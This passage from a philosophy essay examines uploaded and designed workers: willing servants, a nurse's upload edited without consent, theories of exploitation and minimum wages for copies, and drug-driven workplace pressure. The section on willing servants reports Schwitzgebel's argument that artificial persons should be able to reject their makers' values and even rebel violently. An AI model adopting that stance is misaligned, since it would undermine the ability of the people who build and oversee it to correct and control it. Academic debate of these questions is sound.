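These costs would give employers a reason to offer jobs that few copies want to leave. But employers could also save money by copying only people who never object. A right to refuse copying would not prevent this, because the two compliant uploads in the example would agree to every new copy. A limit on the number of copies per person would work better. If the limit were 10,000, a workforce of ten million would need at least 1,000 originals. If one person in 500 accepted, the firm would have to ask 500,000 people, and it might find it cheaper to shorten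 the hours. The limit would also leave clients with fewer copies of the best accountant and probably higher prices.

To guard against engineered consent, an inspector could also test a job offer on an earlier saved state of the worker. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar check, in which earlier states of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. The inspector would run a copy of Nora saved before the firm approached her, show her how many earlier copies had asked to stop, and ask whether she would still agree. This might take an hour of computing for each offer. The inspector would then have to store or retire this copy, since she would have the same rights as any other.

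## Workers designed to want to serve

A firm that couldn't find enough compliant people to copy could make them by editing an upload's desires, designing a child's genes or building an artificial person who wanted the job from the start. Philosophers call such a worker a willing servant. If an inspector asked a willing servant whether she wanted to leave, she would say that she loved her work.

Suppose the upload of a nurse called Irene works for a medical advice line. Each day she works eight hours, sleeps eight and spends the rest with her sister or singing in a choir. She likes nursing but resents overtime. One night, without asking her, the company pauses her and edits her file so that she no longer minds having no free time. From then on she works sixteen hours a day, as cheerfully as before. The company pays for her computing around the clock, so the edit halves the cost of each hour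 she works.

Most philosophers who debate willing servants imagine an AI with the intelligence and moral status of a human, and ask whether anyone may build it to enjoy serving. Their arguments mostly depend on the AI being a person, so they largely apply to a human designed before birth too. Irene's case is different because she had other desires first.

### Petersen's defence

The best-known defence of willing servants is the philosopher Steve Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He imagines a robot that finds clean laundry as rewarding as humans find sex, and that arrives at a house hoping to do the washing. Petersen opposes slavery, but he thinks only someone forced to work against their will is a slave, and nobody forces this robot. If the robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, he thinks making it continue would be slavery.

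Petersen argues that the robot's makers deprive it of nothing. If they had built a robot that loved sculpture, they would have made somebody else, which is the non-identity problem again. He accepts that it may be wrong to make the launderer instead of the sculptor, if sculpture makes for a better life, but the makers could build both. If it were wrong to add a contented life of simple pleasures to the world, he says, then every dolphin's birth would make the world slightly worse.

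He also thinks the desires belong to the robot, whoever put them there. Breeders gave retrievers their love of fetching, but the dog itself still wants to fetch. He therefore denies that the robot's owners treat it as a mere means, which Kant held to be wrong, because the robot is doing what it most wants to do when it washes their clothes.

Humans do not choose their basic desires any more than designed workers would. Petersen makes this point in *Designing People to Serve* by imagining the Person-o-Matic, a machine that builds people to order from flesh or metal. Suppose that natural selection eventually produces humans who enjoy helping others more than anything else. Few people would say that these humans lacked freedom. The Person-o-Matic could build an exact duplicate of one today. If the evolved human is free and the duplicate is not, then two people who are identical down to the last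 molecule can differ in freedom because of how they came to exist.

The duplicate case is hard to answer, though some of Petersen's critics think a person's origin can affect their freedom. Petersen himself sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about willing servants, but he gives the feeling little weight because similar feelings have so often been prejudice. He also warns that people once thought they had good reasons for human slavery, and that anyone able to build such robots would have a strong incentive to find reasons for using them.

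In Petersen's Person-o-Matic thought experiment, it makes no moral difference whether a person is made of flesh or metal, so his defence also covers some designed humans. It fits embryo selection best, because a different embryo would have become a different child. It fits gene editing less well, because editing an embryo that the parents would have implanted anyway may produce the same child with different desires. Petersen agrees that it is wrong to engineer a particular person into a less fulfilling life.

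### What the servant might lose

The philosopher Mark Walker had already objected in 2006 with the example of a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, which leaves the factory longing to look after one family's children and begs to be allowed to. Walker calls the nanny a "happy slave" and argues that its makers wrong it by robbing it of the ability to choose its own plan of life. Petersen replies that the nanny can reconsider its desires as well as any human can, and that it is odd to speak of robbery when the nanny never had another plan to lose.

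*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) considers servants who enjoy their work, may leave at any time, never have to do anything immoral and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. Their only desires concern their service. Bales argues that making such a servant still impairs its autonomy, meaning its ability to govern itself. This objection does not depend on the servant having been robbed of anything.

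One reason is that all the servant's desires depend on someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, though, she has some wishes of her own.

This reason does not apply to Petersen's robot, which loves laundry for its own sake. But Bales also objects that a maker who gives someone a desire because it will be useful to the maker treats that person as a tool. He believes a person's autonomy depends partly on how others treat them and how they came to have their desires, so he can say that Petersen's two identical people differ in autonomy because somebody designed one of them for a purpose.

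He supports the claim about origins with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into being as industrious as Ann. They now have much the same values, but only Ann seems autonomous.

Mele's example is better evidence about edited people than about newly created ones, because the dean took away Beth's way of life, while a new servant has lost nothing of the kind. For new servants, Bales has to rely more on the idea that designing someone for one's own use is disrespectful.

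Bales also answers the non-identity problem. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the toilet, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, wrongs her even if she ends up no worse off. The comparison is imperfect, because she existed and had already ordered. Bales's closer example is Kavka's couple and their slave child. Bales follows the philosopher Doran Smolkin, who holds that a creator wrongs someone by giving them a life without one of the central goods, such as autonomy.

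Bales concludes that there are strong reasons not to make willing servants, but does not claim that doing so is always wrong. He allows that an artificial person might keep its autonomy if it had many other desires and could give most of them up.

Schwitzgebel and Garza object that a willing servant may lack self-respect. In one of their cases, a servant would gladly die to prevent a 1 per cent chance of its owner's death. The servant has badly misjudged what its own life is worth, and they blame whoever designed it that way. They propose that if an artificial mind deserves human-level moral consideration, its makers should design it to appreciate its own value.

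*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) extends the argument to gentler cases. Its main example is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who devotes herself entirely to one girl and ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be strange to respect every person except oneself. He imagines a woman who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and thinks they all deserve respect. It would make no sense for her to withdraw that respect from one passenger when she realises that the passenger is herself.

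Schwitzgebel does not object to humble work. He gives the example of Cam, a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s. Cam spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. He serves others all day, but he doesn't treat his own interests as less important than theirs. Schwitzgebel says that an artificial person who lived like Cam would quit if conditions became bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

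He therefore concludes that artificial persons should be able to reject their makers' values and even rebel, violently if people oppress them badly enough. He would allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as when the survival of humanity depended on an obedient machine. Giving artificial persons the ability to rebel could be dangerous if they were much more powerful than humans. For ordinary workers, though, much of what he asks for is the ability to refuse, complain and leave.

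The self-respect objection applies to fewer servants than Bales's objection. A robot that loved laundry but would leave if its owners abused it might have as much self-respect as Cam. Schwitzgebel also accepts that the objection will not persuade classical utilitarians, who would probably welcome a large population of happy servants.

### The maker's character and other people

The fault might also lie in the maker's character. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, lists this among six possible objections to making willing servants. He had defended it in 2019, arguing that the makers show the vice of manipulativeness, which is being too ready to arrange matters so that others do what one wants. A programmer who makes it almost impossible for a servant to want another career decides a question that the servant should answer by its own reasoning.

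The objection that the maker is manipulative does not require a victim. It could hold even if the servant were fully autonomous and glad to exist, so Petersen's arguments about deprivation do not answer it. But it does not fully explain what is wrong. If a maker produced the same servant by accident, nobody would have been manipulative, yet the servant's life might still be far too narrow. Manipulativeness also comes in degrees, and a slightly manipulative act can be justified if it prevents serious harm.

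Willing servants could also be bad for other people, because someone used to eager service may come to expect it from everyone. Petersen replies that people can know that some of their neighbours like haggis without concluding that they all do, and that education could help. His reply is more convincing for a robot shaped like a laundry bin than for a person, and he admits that engineered humans would make the mistake easier. If half the staff on an advice line never wanted to go home, their manager might easily start to think the other half lazy.

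### Habermas on designing children

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a related worry about human children in *The Future of Human Nature*. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject it, but they can't argue with genes their parents chose. Habermas feared that a designed child might not see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought the choice would make parent and child unequal in a new way, because it is irreversible and the child could never do the same to her parents.

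Shulman and Bostrom consider this worry when they ask whether makers may design digital minds that will reliably uphold certain rights and privileges for humans. They point out two differences between such minds and children:

- A child has an obvious default, since parents can leave the genes to chance. A digital mind may have no default. Its programmers have to give it some preferences, so they might reasonably choose ones with good consequences.
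- A designed desire could conflict with a child's deeper inclinations. She might feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents and sacrifice too much to please them. Engineers might avoid this in a digital mind by making it more unified, or by adding the preference with such a "light touch" that it caused no inner conflict and did not get in the way of the mind's other activities.

The first reply shows that makers of digital minds can't be blamed merely for choosing, but not that they may choose whatever suits them. Parents have to send a child to some school, but that doesn't entitle them to pick the one that will make her most useful to them.

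The second reply deals with suffering better than with inequality. A servant with no inner conflict may be happier, but has less reason to question what its makers did. A mild preference would leave a worker more room for other plans, but might not do what an employer wants. A liking for nursing that she can easily set aside won't keep her working sixteen hours a day.

Neither reply helps parents who want an obedient child. They could have left her genes to chance, and nobody knows how to add obedience without affecting the rest of her character.

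### The edited nurse

Petersen, the main defender of willing servants, would condemn the company's edit to Irene. He limits his argument to persons designed from scratch and calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give existing people servile desires against their will.

Most of the objections also become stronger. Walker's charge of robbery now applies, because the company took evenings that Irene cared about. She is in the same position as Beth after the hypnosis. The company has also shown more contempt for her reasoning than the maker of a new servant would, because she already had good reasons for wanting to go home.

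Shulman and Bostrom's replies fail in Irene's case. She had a default, which was to stay as she was. A light edit could also cause the conflict they hope to avoid. She still loves her sister and remembers looking forward to choir practice, so she may wonder why she no longer minds missing them. The company could prevent this by weakening those attachments too, but that would take even more from her.

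Bales's objection about dependent desires does not apply to Irene, because she likes nursing for its own sake. The objection about self-respect is also less useful here, because she may have plenty of it. She might still demand her pay and refuse to work with a rude supervisor. Anyone who met her without knowing about the edit might take her for a contented workaholic. The wrong lies mainly in how she came to be that way, so an interview would be a poor way to detect it.

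The company might claim it edited a copy of Irene before starting her. The unedited Irene still goes to choir, and the copy has never minded a long day since the company started her. If the copy is a new person, the company could say it designed her from scratch, as Petersen's makers design their robot. If she is Irene, the company has overridden her wishes.

The claim is weak even if the copy is a new person. Chomanski thinks it is worse to override someone's values than to instil values in a blank mind, because overriding them attacks capacities that developed independently of whoever interferes. Irene's wish for free time developed over decades in which the company had no part in her life. That wish, and the friendships and memories that gave her reasons for it, were already in the file when the company edited it, so the company was changing values it had not created, even though the copy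 was not yet running.

The case would be different if Irene asked for the edit, because Petersen's exclusion covers only changes made against a person's will. Some people would like to mind night shifts less, and they could regard the edit much as they regard a drug that reduces a craving. But Irene's request would be weaker evidence that she wants the edit if she could lose her job by refusing it. An inspector could therefore ask an earlier saved state of Irene whether she approves of the change, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest.

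An edit can also be hard to undo fairly. Suppose an inspector discovers Irene's edit after ten years, when she is happy and does not want her old desires back. Restoring them by force would override the wishes of an existing person, just as the company did. The inspector could start her old backup, but that would produce a second Irene with ten years missing and leave the first one unchanged. It would be better to tell the edited Irene what happened, shorten her hours and offer to reverse the change for a trial period. If the inspector had found the edit within a day, the case for simply restoring her would be much stronger, because she would lose almost nothing.

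The same reasoning applies to a living nurse whose employer secretly gave her a drug or implant that removed her wish to go home. She would have no backup, so a permanent change would be even harder to put right.

### Whether to punish the makers

Chomanski accepts that making willing servants may be immoral but argues that the criminal law should generally permit it. He begins with the view, associated with John Stuart Mill, that the state may punish people only for harming others. If a servant's life is worth living, its maker has arguably harmed nobody, because the servant would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem).

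Chomanski then supposes that the maker does harm the servant. In one of his cases, a professor who wants a talented student to continue his research persuades her to do a doctorate in philosophy by hiding other careers that would suit her equally well. In another, two farmers conceive a son, Ronald, to work on their farm, and give him genes that make him likely to obey and to enjoy farm work. They would let him leave if he asked. Chomanski thinks the professor and the farmers act wrongly, but that a neighbour who locked the farmers in a barn for a year would be going too far. He infers that the state would also be going too far if it punished them as criminals, because criminal punishment relies on force too.

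One could argue for punishing the farmers by appealing to Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. Chomanski replies that philosophers dispute this right, and that states do not enforce every right by punishing people. For example, a United Nations convention gives children freedom of expression, but nobody expects the police to arrest a parent who tells a child to stop talking and do her homework. He adds that the right may not protect artificial persons at all. Feinberg thought that newborn children already have some character of their own, which helps to shape what they become, whereas an artificial person may have only the character its makers gave it.

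The comparison with the neighbour is not enough to support Chomanski's conclusion. A neighbour who locked a burglar in a barn for a year would also be going too far, but few people conclude that burglary should be legal. Courts, unlike the neighbour, hear evidence and can choose a milder penalty, such as a fine. Chomanski answers that the threat of force lies behind milder measures too, but this is equally true of food-hygiene rules. His cases give good reason not to imprison people for bad career advice, but much less reason to let a company produce a million obedient workers.

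He might make an exception for extreme servility, such as a servant who would die to spare its owner a minor discomfort. Any exact legal threshold would be partly arbitrary, so he suggests a vague law that each community could apply in its own way.

Editing an existing person differs from designing a new one. In another version of the professor's story, he slips a mind-control pill into the student's water instead of misleading her. Chomanski grants that using force against this professor might be justified, partly because the pill overrides the student's existing capacity to decide. He uses this difference to excuse people who design new minds, but it also counts against the company that edited Irene.

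A ban on such edits would also be easier to apply than a ban on making willing servants. A court judging a new mind would have to decide how much eagerness to serve is too much, but in Irene's case it could compare her files from before and after the edit and check whether she had agreed to it. The law would therefore have to require companies to keep the earlier file.

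## When cheap enhanced labour is exploitation

Suppose an uploaded engineer called Priya, whom nobody has edited, understands a job offer and freely accepts it. Her employer could still exploit her, because exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that this can happen in a deal that leaves both sides better off. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, is an easier case to judge because her makers give her neither pay nor a choice. Philosophers disagree much more about whether workers are exploited when they agree to a deal and gain from it.

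Priya's job could take two forms. In the competitive job, many firms run engineers as good as she is, and copying has driven her pay down to what it costs to run her. In the sole-owner job, computing is cheaper, and one company owns the only scan of Priya, whose talent no other upload can match.

| Per hour | Competitive job | Sole-owner job |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Priya's pay | $9.90 | $5.00 |
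| Her running cost, which she pays | $9.90 | $2.00 |
| Left for Priya | $0 | $3.00 |
| Employer keeps | $0.10 | $5.00 |

Priya is better off in the sole-owner job, although her employer there keeps fifty times as much.

### The price in a competitive market

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined a fair price as the price a competitive market would produce if neither side lacked information or acted under undue pressure. An employer exploits a worker by using her weak position to get better terms than that.

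*Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard 2021) illustrates this with one of Wertheimer's examples. A motorist is stuck in a snowstorm and would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. A lone rescuer could charge him the full 100. If a second rescuer turns up, competition pushes the price down to 50, the least that either would accept. The motorist still has to pay someone, but neither rescuer can take unfair advantage of him.

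By this test, the competitive job is fair. If a firm could afford to pay Priya $9.95, it would hire her away from her employer. The ten cents her employer keeps must cover the cost of finding clients and a normal return for investors. Priya needs a job to keep running, but people also need food, and Wertheimer did not think that competing supermarkets exploit them.

Whether the sole-owner job is exploitative depends on which competitive market we compare it with. If rival firms could bid for Priya's time, they would push her pay up to nearly $10, so the company underpays her by almost $5. But if rivals could also run copies of her, competition between the copies would push both her pay and the price of her work down to about $2. Compared with that market, the company pays Priya $3 too much and charges its clients $8 too much. If the company needs all of the $5 it keeps to recover the cost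 of the scan, it may not be exploiting anyone.

Richard doubts that competition guarantees fairness. He argues that a fairer wage can exist even when a labour market is in equilibrium, but that the costs of making and enforcing contracts stop the market from reaching it. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the test also ignores how well off the two sides are to begin with. The competitive job passes the test even though Priya has nothing left after paying for her computer.

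### Power over someone who needs the job

In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) defines exploitation by power instead of price. On his definition, A economically exploits B if and only if they are in a systematic relationship in which A uses B's economic vulnerability to appropriate B's labour or its fruits. B is economically vulnerable to A when A's ownership of productive property, such as land, machines or computers, gives A power over B. Vrousalis regards such exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, and it can occur at an ordinary price. Both of Priya's jobs can therefore count as exploitation on his definition.

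In the sole-owner job, the company has obvious power over Priya because nobody else can run her. In the competitive job, she can leave one employer for another, which makes her less vulnerable by Chomanski's measure. But Vrousalis imagines three thugs, none of whom could beat up their victim alone. One demands the victim's money while the other two stand by, then runs off with all of it, having used a power that only the group has. Similarly, Priya can refuse any one firm but not all the firms that own computers.

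In *How exploiters dominate*, Vrousalis (2019) gives an example much like Wertheimer's snowstorm. A woman is stuck in a pit in the desert. One passer-by will pull her out if she works for him for the rest of her life at $1 a day, and another offers $2. She accepts the $2, and Vrousalis thinks the second passer-by exploits her despite the competition. This is weaker evidence against Wertheimer than it seems, because rivals for a lifetime of labour would normally keep bidding until the wage was close to what the work was worth. To answer Wertheimer, Vrousalis needs his more general claim that even under perfect competition, people without property have to serve those who own it.

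The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that using someone's need is not wrong unless the terms are unfair. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, which is fine if the price is reasonable. An employer who keeps ten cents of every ten dollars seems similar to the sandwich seller. Priya's need is much greater than the customer's, since she stops running if she cannot pay for her computer, but that does not make the employer's margin unfair. Her need is a better reason to object to her having no other way to stay alive.

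In his later paper, Vrousalis argues that exploiters wrong people by getting them to treat the exploiter's power over them as their reason to act. A willing servant who loves the work for its own sake may not be acting for that reason. This version therefore gives weaker grounds for criticising the servant's employer, although whoever made the servant may still have done wrong.

### Unpaid labour

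Karl Marx held that capitalists exploit workers by making them sell their labour for less than the full value of what they produce. Workers have to accept this because they own no workshops or machines and would otherwise starve. Some later Marxists define exploitation more exactly, saying that A exploits B if and only if A extracts forced, unpaid, surplus labour from B.

Marx measured the rate of exploitation as the surplus the employer keeps divided by wages (S/V). In the competitive job the rate is 0.10/9.90, or about 1 per cent, and Priya works six minutes of a ten-hour day unpaid. In the sole-owner job the rate is 5/5, or 100 per cent, and she works five hours unpaid.

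These figures assume that the $9.90 is a true cost. If the employer owns the computer and running it costs $6, the employer gains $4 an hour and Priya does four hours of unpaid work a day. Marx counted machines separately from wages, but an upload's computer is both the machine she works on and her equivalent of food. If the employer supplied the computer and paid her nothing, V would be zero and the rate undefined.

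Marx's theory seems to rely on the idea that labour creates all economic value, which most economists have abandoned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that, to be exploited, workers need only create the products that have value, not the value itself. It is harder to answer the objection that forced and unpaid labour is not enough for exploitation. Governments force workers to support people who are too ill to work, yet few would say that the ill exploit them.

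Vrousalis thinks exploitation still requires the exploiter to get more labour than he gives back. He imagines an owner with two slaves, one who produces a surplus and one who produces only enough to keep herself alive. The owner dominates both but exploits only the first. If Priya's running cost and pay rose to $10, her employer would keep nothing and would no longer exploit her by this standard, but her life would be no better.

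### Background injustice

Other theories put the blame on the conditions in which people make their deals. The economist John Roemer's definition of capitalist exploitation compares society with one in which a group leaves and takes some property with it. Group A exploits group B, which is everyone else, if and only if:

1. B would be better off leaving with its own skills and an equal share per head of society's transferable property.
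2. A would be worse off leaving on the same terms.
3. A would be worse off if B left with only what B now owns.

Uploads in the competitive job own no computers. If they had an equal share of the hardware and power stations, they could keep whatever part of the $9.90 now goes to the owners as profit. By Roemer's definition, those owners probably exploit Priya more than her employer does. But copying makes an equal share per head a strange standard. In a society of 100 humans and one upload, the upload would be due about 1 per cent. If she made 899 copies of herself, she and the copies would together be due 90 per cent.

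On Hillel Steiner's historical theory, A exploits B when an earlier injustice makes A gain more from a deal and B gain less. If Priya is poor because the law once barred uploads from owning property, an employer who pays her less as a result exploits her. The employer does not exploit her if her pay is low only because many people freely chose to make copies. Whether the sole-owner job is exploitative might depend on whether the company bought the scan fairly or took advantage of a dying woman.

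The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that an earlier injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. A rescuer who demands everything a stranded hiker owns exploits her, even if she is stranded because she planned poorly. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from the crime but doesn't exploit the owner.

Structural theories fit the competitive job best, because an employer who paid Priya $11 for work that sells for $10 would soon go bankrupt. It would make more sense to criticise the rules that leave uploads without property, and any firm that lobbied to keep those rules.

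### Whether a bad deal can be worse than no deal

The company in the sole-owner job could say that it never had to hire Priya and that she gains $3 an hour. This defence relies on the non-worseness claim, which Wertheimer named but did not accept. The claim is that if A has a right not to deal with B at all, a deal between them cannot be worse than no deal, provided both sides benefit and consent and nobody else is harmed.

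The claim became prominent in the debate over sweatshops, which are factories with low pay, long hours and often dangerous conditions. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) traces how Zwolinski's defence of sweatshops developed. In 2007 Zwolinski argued that people choose sweatshop jobs because their other options are worse, so consumers and governments have a strong moral reason not to put those jobs at risk. In 2008 he argued more generally that it would be puzzling if giving someone a little help were worse than giving none.

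Zwolinski's critics reply that many multinational companies could afford to pay a living wage, and that some sweatshops break labour laws or coerce their staff. In 2012 Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell responded to the point about wages with the example of a worker who gets $1 for making a $100 pair of shoes. Most of the other $99 pays for materials, transport, advertising and shops, and they claimed that the maker's profit margin is no higher than in other competitive industries. In effect, Zwolinski and Powell think sweatshops resemble Priya's competitive job, while many critics think they resemble the sole-owner job.

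Faraci accepts that outsiders should sometimes leave an unfair deal alone, but denies that this excuses the employer. Suppose a boat owner will save a drowning swimmer only for $10,000, and nobody else can help. Bystanders should not stop the rescue, but the boat owner still acts wrongly. The swimmer's agreement does not excuse the boat owner either. Someone who is owed $100 may accept $50 because she has no way to get the rest, but the debtor still owes her the other $50.

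Faraci also answers Zwolinski's puzzle. It would be absurd to tell people that they may give nothing to charity but must give a tenth of their income if they give anything. Employment differs from charity because employer and worker produce something together, and fairness limits how much of it the employer may keep. This reply is strong when the company keeps $5 of every $10, but weak when it keeps ten cents.

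Vrousalis makes a similar point with a version of the fable about the ant and the grasshopper. Ant has shelter for the winter and Grasshopper, who sang all summer, has none. The numbers show how well each of them does:

| Ant's choice | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offer shelter in return for sweatshop work | 12 | 2 |
| Offer free shelter | 10 | 3 |

Both are better off with the sweatshop than with nothing. But Vrousalis thinks that if Ant decides to help, he must not choose the sweatshop when he could offer free shelter without losing anything.

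One could also accept the non-worseness claim and conclude that doing nothing is worse than people think, as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* suggests. On this reading, a society that leaves an uploaded person in storage for a century may treat her worse than a firm that wakes her for a badly paid job. This would not imply that anyone neglects a copy that nobody has made.

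*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues, more radically, that workers validly consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that these cases are not wrong if valid consent makes a deal permissible. This argument is less reassuring when an employer has searched thousands of uploads for one who will consent.

Uploads also make the claim harder to apply. Before a company starts a copy, it may have a right not to deal with her. Once she is running on its computers, ending the deal could mean switching her off, and the company has no obvious right to do that. The deal may also fail the condition that nobody else is harmed, because each copy lowers the pay of other engineers. Economists usually leave such losses out because clients gain from the lower price, but that gain doesn't help an engineer who can no longer afford the computing she needs to run.

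### Who should own a copied skill

Whether $5 an hour is too much for the company to take depends partly on who has a right to the income from Priya's skill. Suppose the company spent $50 million on scanning her and now runs 5,000 copies, each working 2,000 hours a year. At $5 an hour, it recovers that money in one year. If only one scan in ten produces a worker clients want, recovering the cost of all ten takes ten years. The need to recover these costs supports a temporary right to a fee, like a patent, but not a permanent one.

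The company can have a right to a fee without a right to control the file. If it also decides whether Priya runs, she depends on it for her life, and it can use that dependence to take more than the fee.

The original has a claim because she spent years learning engineering. If she continues as an upload who stays at home, a royalty of $1 for each hour a copy works would bring her $10 million a year. But every copy remembers the same years of study, and if the copies are also Priya, they did the studying too. An original who stopped working and lived on the royalties could be exploiting her copies by Vrousalis's definition, especially if they needed her permission to run.

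The copies have the strongest claim to pay, since they do the work. But if each copy could sell the file, one of the 5,000 might sell it to a rival firm, and competition would then drive everyone's pay down to $2. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may depend on the intellectual property it embodies to make a living, and suggest that related copies could share the rights to it. They add that the law might have to restrict sales by individual copies so that developers still have a reason to invest. Shared ownership would protect the copies' income, but it would also keep prices high for clients and make it harder for other engineers to learn Priya's methods.

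The public can argue that it paid for Priya's education and that nobody earns an inborn talent. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs holds that people should share the income that comes from scarce resources, including part of the pay for scarce jobs. Much of the $10 is income of this kind, because the work would sell for about $2 if anyone could run a copy. A tax could take part of this income after the company had recovered its costs, but taxing all of it would leave the copies with only enough to cover their running cost.

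On these arguments, the copies should share control of the file and receive most of the income, the company should get a temporary fee, and the original and the public should have smaller shares.

### Minimum wages for workers who can be copied

A minimum wage would affect the two jobs differently. In the competitive job, a $12 hourly minimum would make Priya cost more than clients now pay. Firms would stop hiring her unless they could raise their prices, and at higher prices clients would buy less of her work. Fewer engineers would have jobs, but those who did would be paid more.

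The company that owns the only scan can afford to pay more, but it can also respond to a higher wage by running fewer copies. Suppose demand for Priya's work falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $15 an hour. If she is paid $5 an hour, the company makes the most profit by charging $10. If a law raised her pay to $8, it would make the most profit by charging $11.50, and clients would buy 30 per cent fewer hours. Of the 5,000 copies, 3,500 would each gain $3 an hour and 1,500 would have no work.

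A limit on the company's share would work better. If the company had to pay at least $5 and could keep no more than $2, it would earn most by charging $7, and clients would buy 60 per cent more hours than before. But its profit would fall by 36 per cent, which might discourage future scans.

Defenders of sweatshops warn that some workers lose their jobs when minimum wages rise. Whether uploads would lose theirs depends on when the law takes effect. If it takes effect before the company makes the copies, the company will make fewer of them, and nobody will be laid off. If it takes effect afterward, 1,500 people could be stored or erased. A government could apply the minimum only to new copies, but firms would then rush to make copies before the deadline.

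Bostrom and Shulman observe that minimum wage laws might have to cover digital workers. Such a law would have to count the hours an upload experiences, because $12 per clock hour is only 1.2 cents per experienced hour for an upload running at a thousand times human speed. It would also have to measure pay after running costs, or an employer could raise wages by $2 and charge the upload $2 more for the computer.

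If a job pays well above the cost of running a copy, almost any number of copies would be glad to have it. Even a well-written minimum wage law would therefore let employers choose the copy who agreed to work hardest, complain least or accept erasure at the end of the day. Human workers have this problem in a milder form.

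## Pressure on living workers to be enhanced

An employer can base everyone's targets on its fastest human staff, even though it can't copy an employee who never complains. If a drug or an implant made some staff faster, the others might have to use it to keep up.

### From a free choice to a condition of the job

Suppose 100 people at an insurance office each settle 40 claims a day. Their manager dismisses anyone whose output is more than 10 per cent below the average, so the cut-off is 36 claims. Ten of the staff want a larger bonus and start taking a drug that keeps them alert for two extra hours a day. Each of them now settles 50 claims.

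The average rises to 41 and the cut-off to 36.9, so the other 90 are still safe. But the bonuses tempt more people to take the drug, and each one raises the cut-off. When the 45th person starts taking it, the cut-off passes 40. The remaining 55 must now take it or lose their jobs, although they work as well as before. Once all 100 take it, everyone works two hours longer and nobody earns a bonus for beating the average. The staff are better off only if their basic pay rises enough to make up for the longer hours and side effects.

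A weaker drug would not push anyone out of this office. If the drug raises output by a fraction e, and a share s of the staff take it, the others fall below the cut-off when

0.9 (1 + es) > 1

This requires es to be more than about 0.11, so a drug that raised output by 10 per cent could never cost the others their jobs. But the outcome depends as much on the manager's rule as on the drug. If he dismissed the ten lowest-ranked people every year, a gain of 2 per cent could decide who lost their job.

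The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a study written with the German armed forces' planning office, predicts that civilian workers will face pressure to be enhanced. It warns that employers may benefit from the competition between workers, or even encourage it, while mental health and social cohesion suffer.

### Which kinds of pressure count as coercion

Building on work by Robert Nozick, Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave them worse off than they have a right to be, and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting. A robber who demands money at gunpoint coerces his victim, because she has a right to keep both her money and her life. An employer who offers a bonus usually does not coerce anyone, because workers who refuse it keep what they had.

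| Source of the pressure | Cost of refusing | Coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager orders a claims handler to take the drug | She loses a job she was doing properly | Yes, if she has a right to keep the job on the agreed terms |
| The manager offers $10,000 a year to anyone who takes it | She misses the bonus | Usually not, even if she badly needs the money |
| Her colleagues take it and the average rises | She falls below the cut-off and loses her job | Not by her colleagues, who have threatened nobody |

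She could lose the same job by refusing an order to take the drug or by falling behind colleagues who take it. In the second case, whether the manager is coercing her depends on what he knows. If he keeps the 10 per cent rule after learning that only people on the drug can meet it, he is in effect telling the rest to take it, even if he never mentions it. If he has no idea why output rose, he may be careless, but he isn't using the threat of dismissal to make anyone take a drug.

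People also disagree about what a worker has a right to. Few would say that a bus company coerces a short-sighted driver by requiring her to wear glasses. Glasses are safe, she can take them off after work, and without them she might kill someone. Requiring a daily stimulant is harder to justify on all three counts, and requiring an implant is harder still.

These distinctions affect which remedy would work. A legal right to refuse the drug protects the claims handler from being ordered to take it, but not from a cut-off that has risen because her colleagues take it. She also needs a limit that binds everyone, such as a maximum working day. Most of her colleagues might vote for such a limit, including many who take the drug only because the others do.

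### What the drugs do for healthy people

The best evidence on rested, healthy adults comes from Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo, and reported each effect as a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average score on the drug − average score on placebo) / standard deviation of the scores

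By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Clearest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating information held in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), suppressing a wrong response (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, methylphenidate would add about three points and modafinil less than two. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties, and each took the drug in a laboratory, so the results are weak evidence of how either drug would affect a 50-year-old who takes it every working day. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a 2014 ethics review, noted that nobody had yet studied the long-term use of these drugs.

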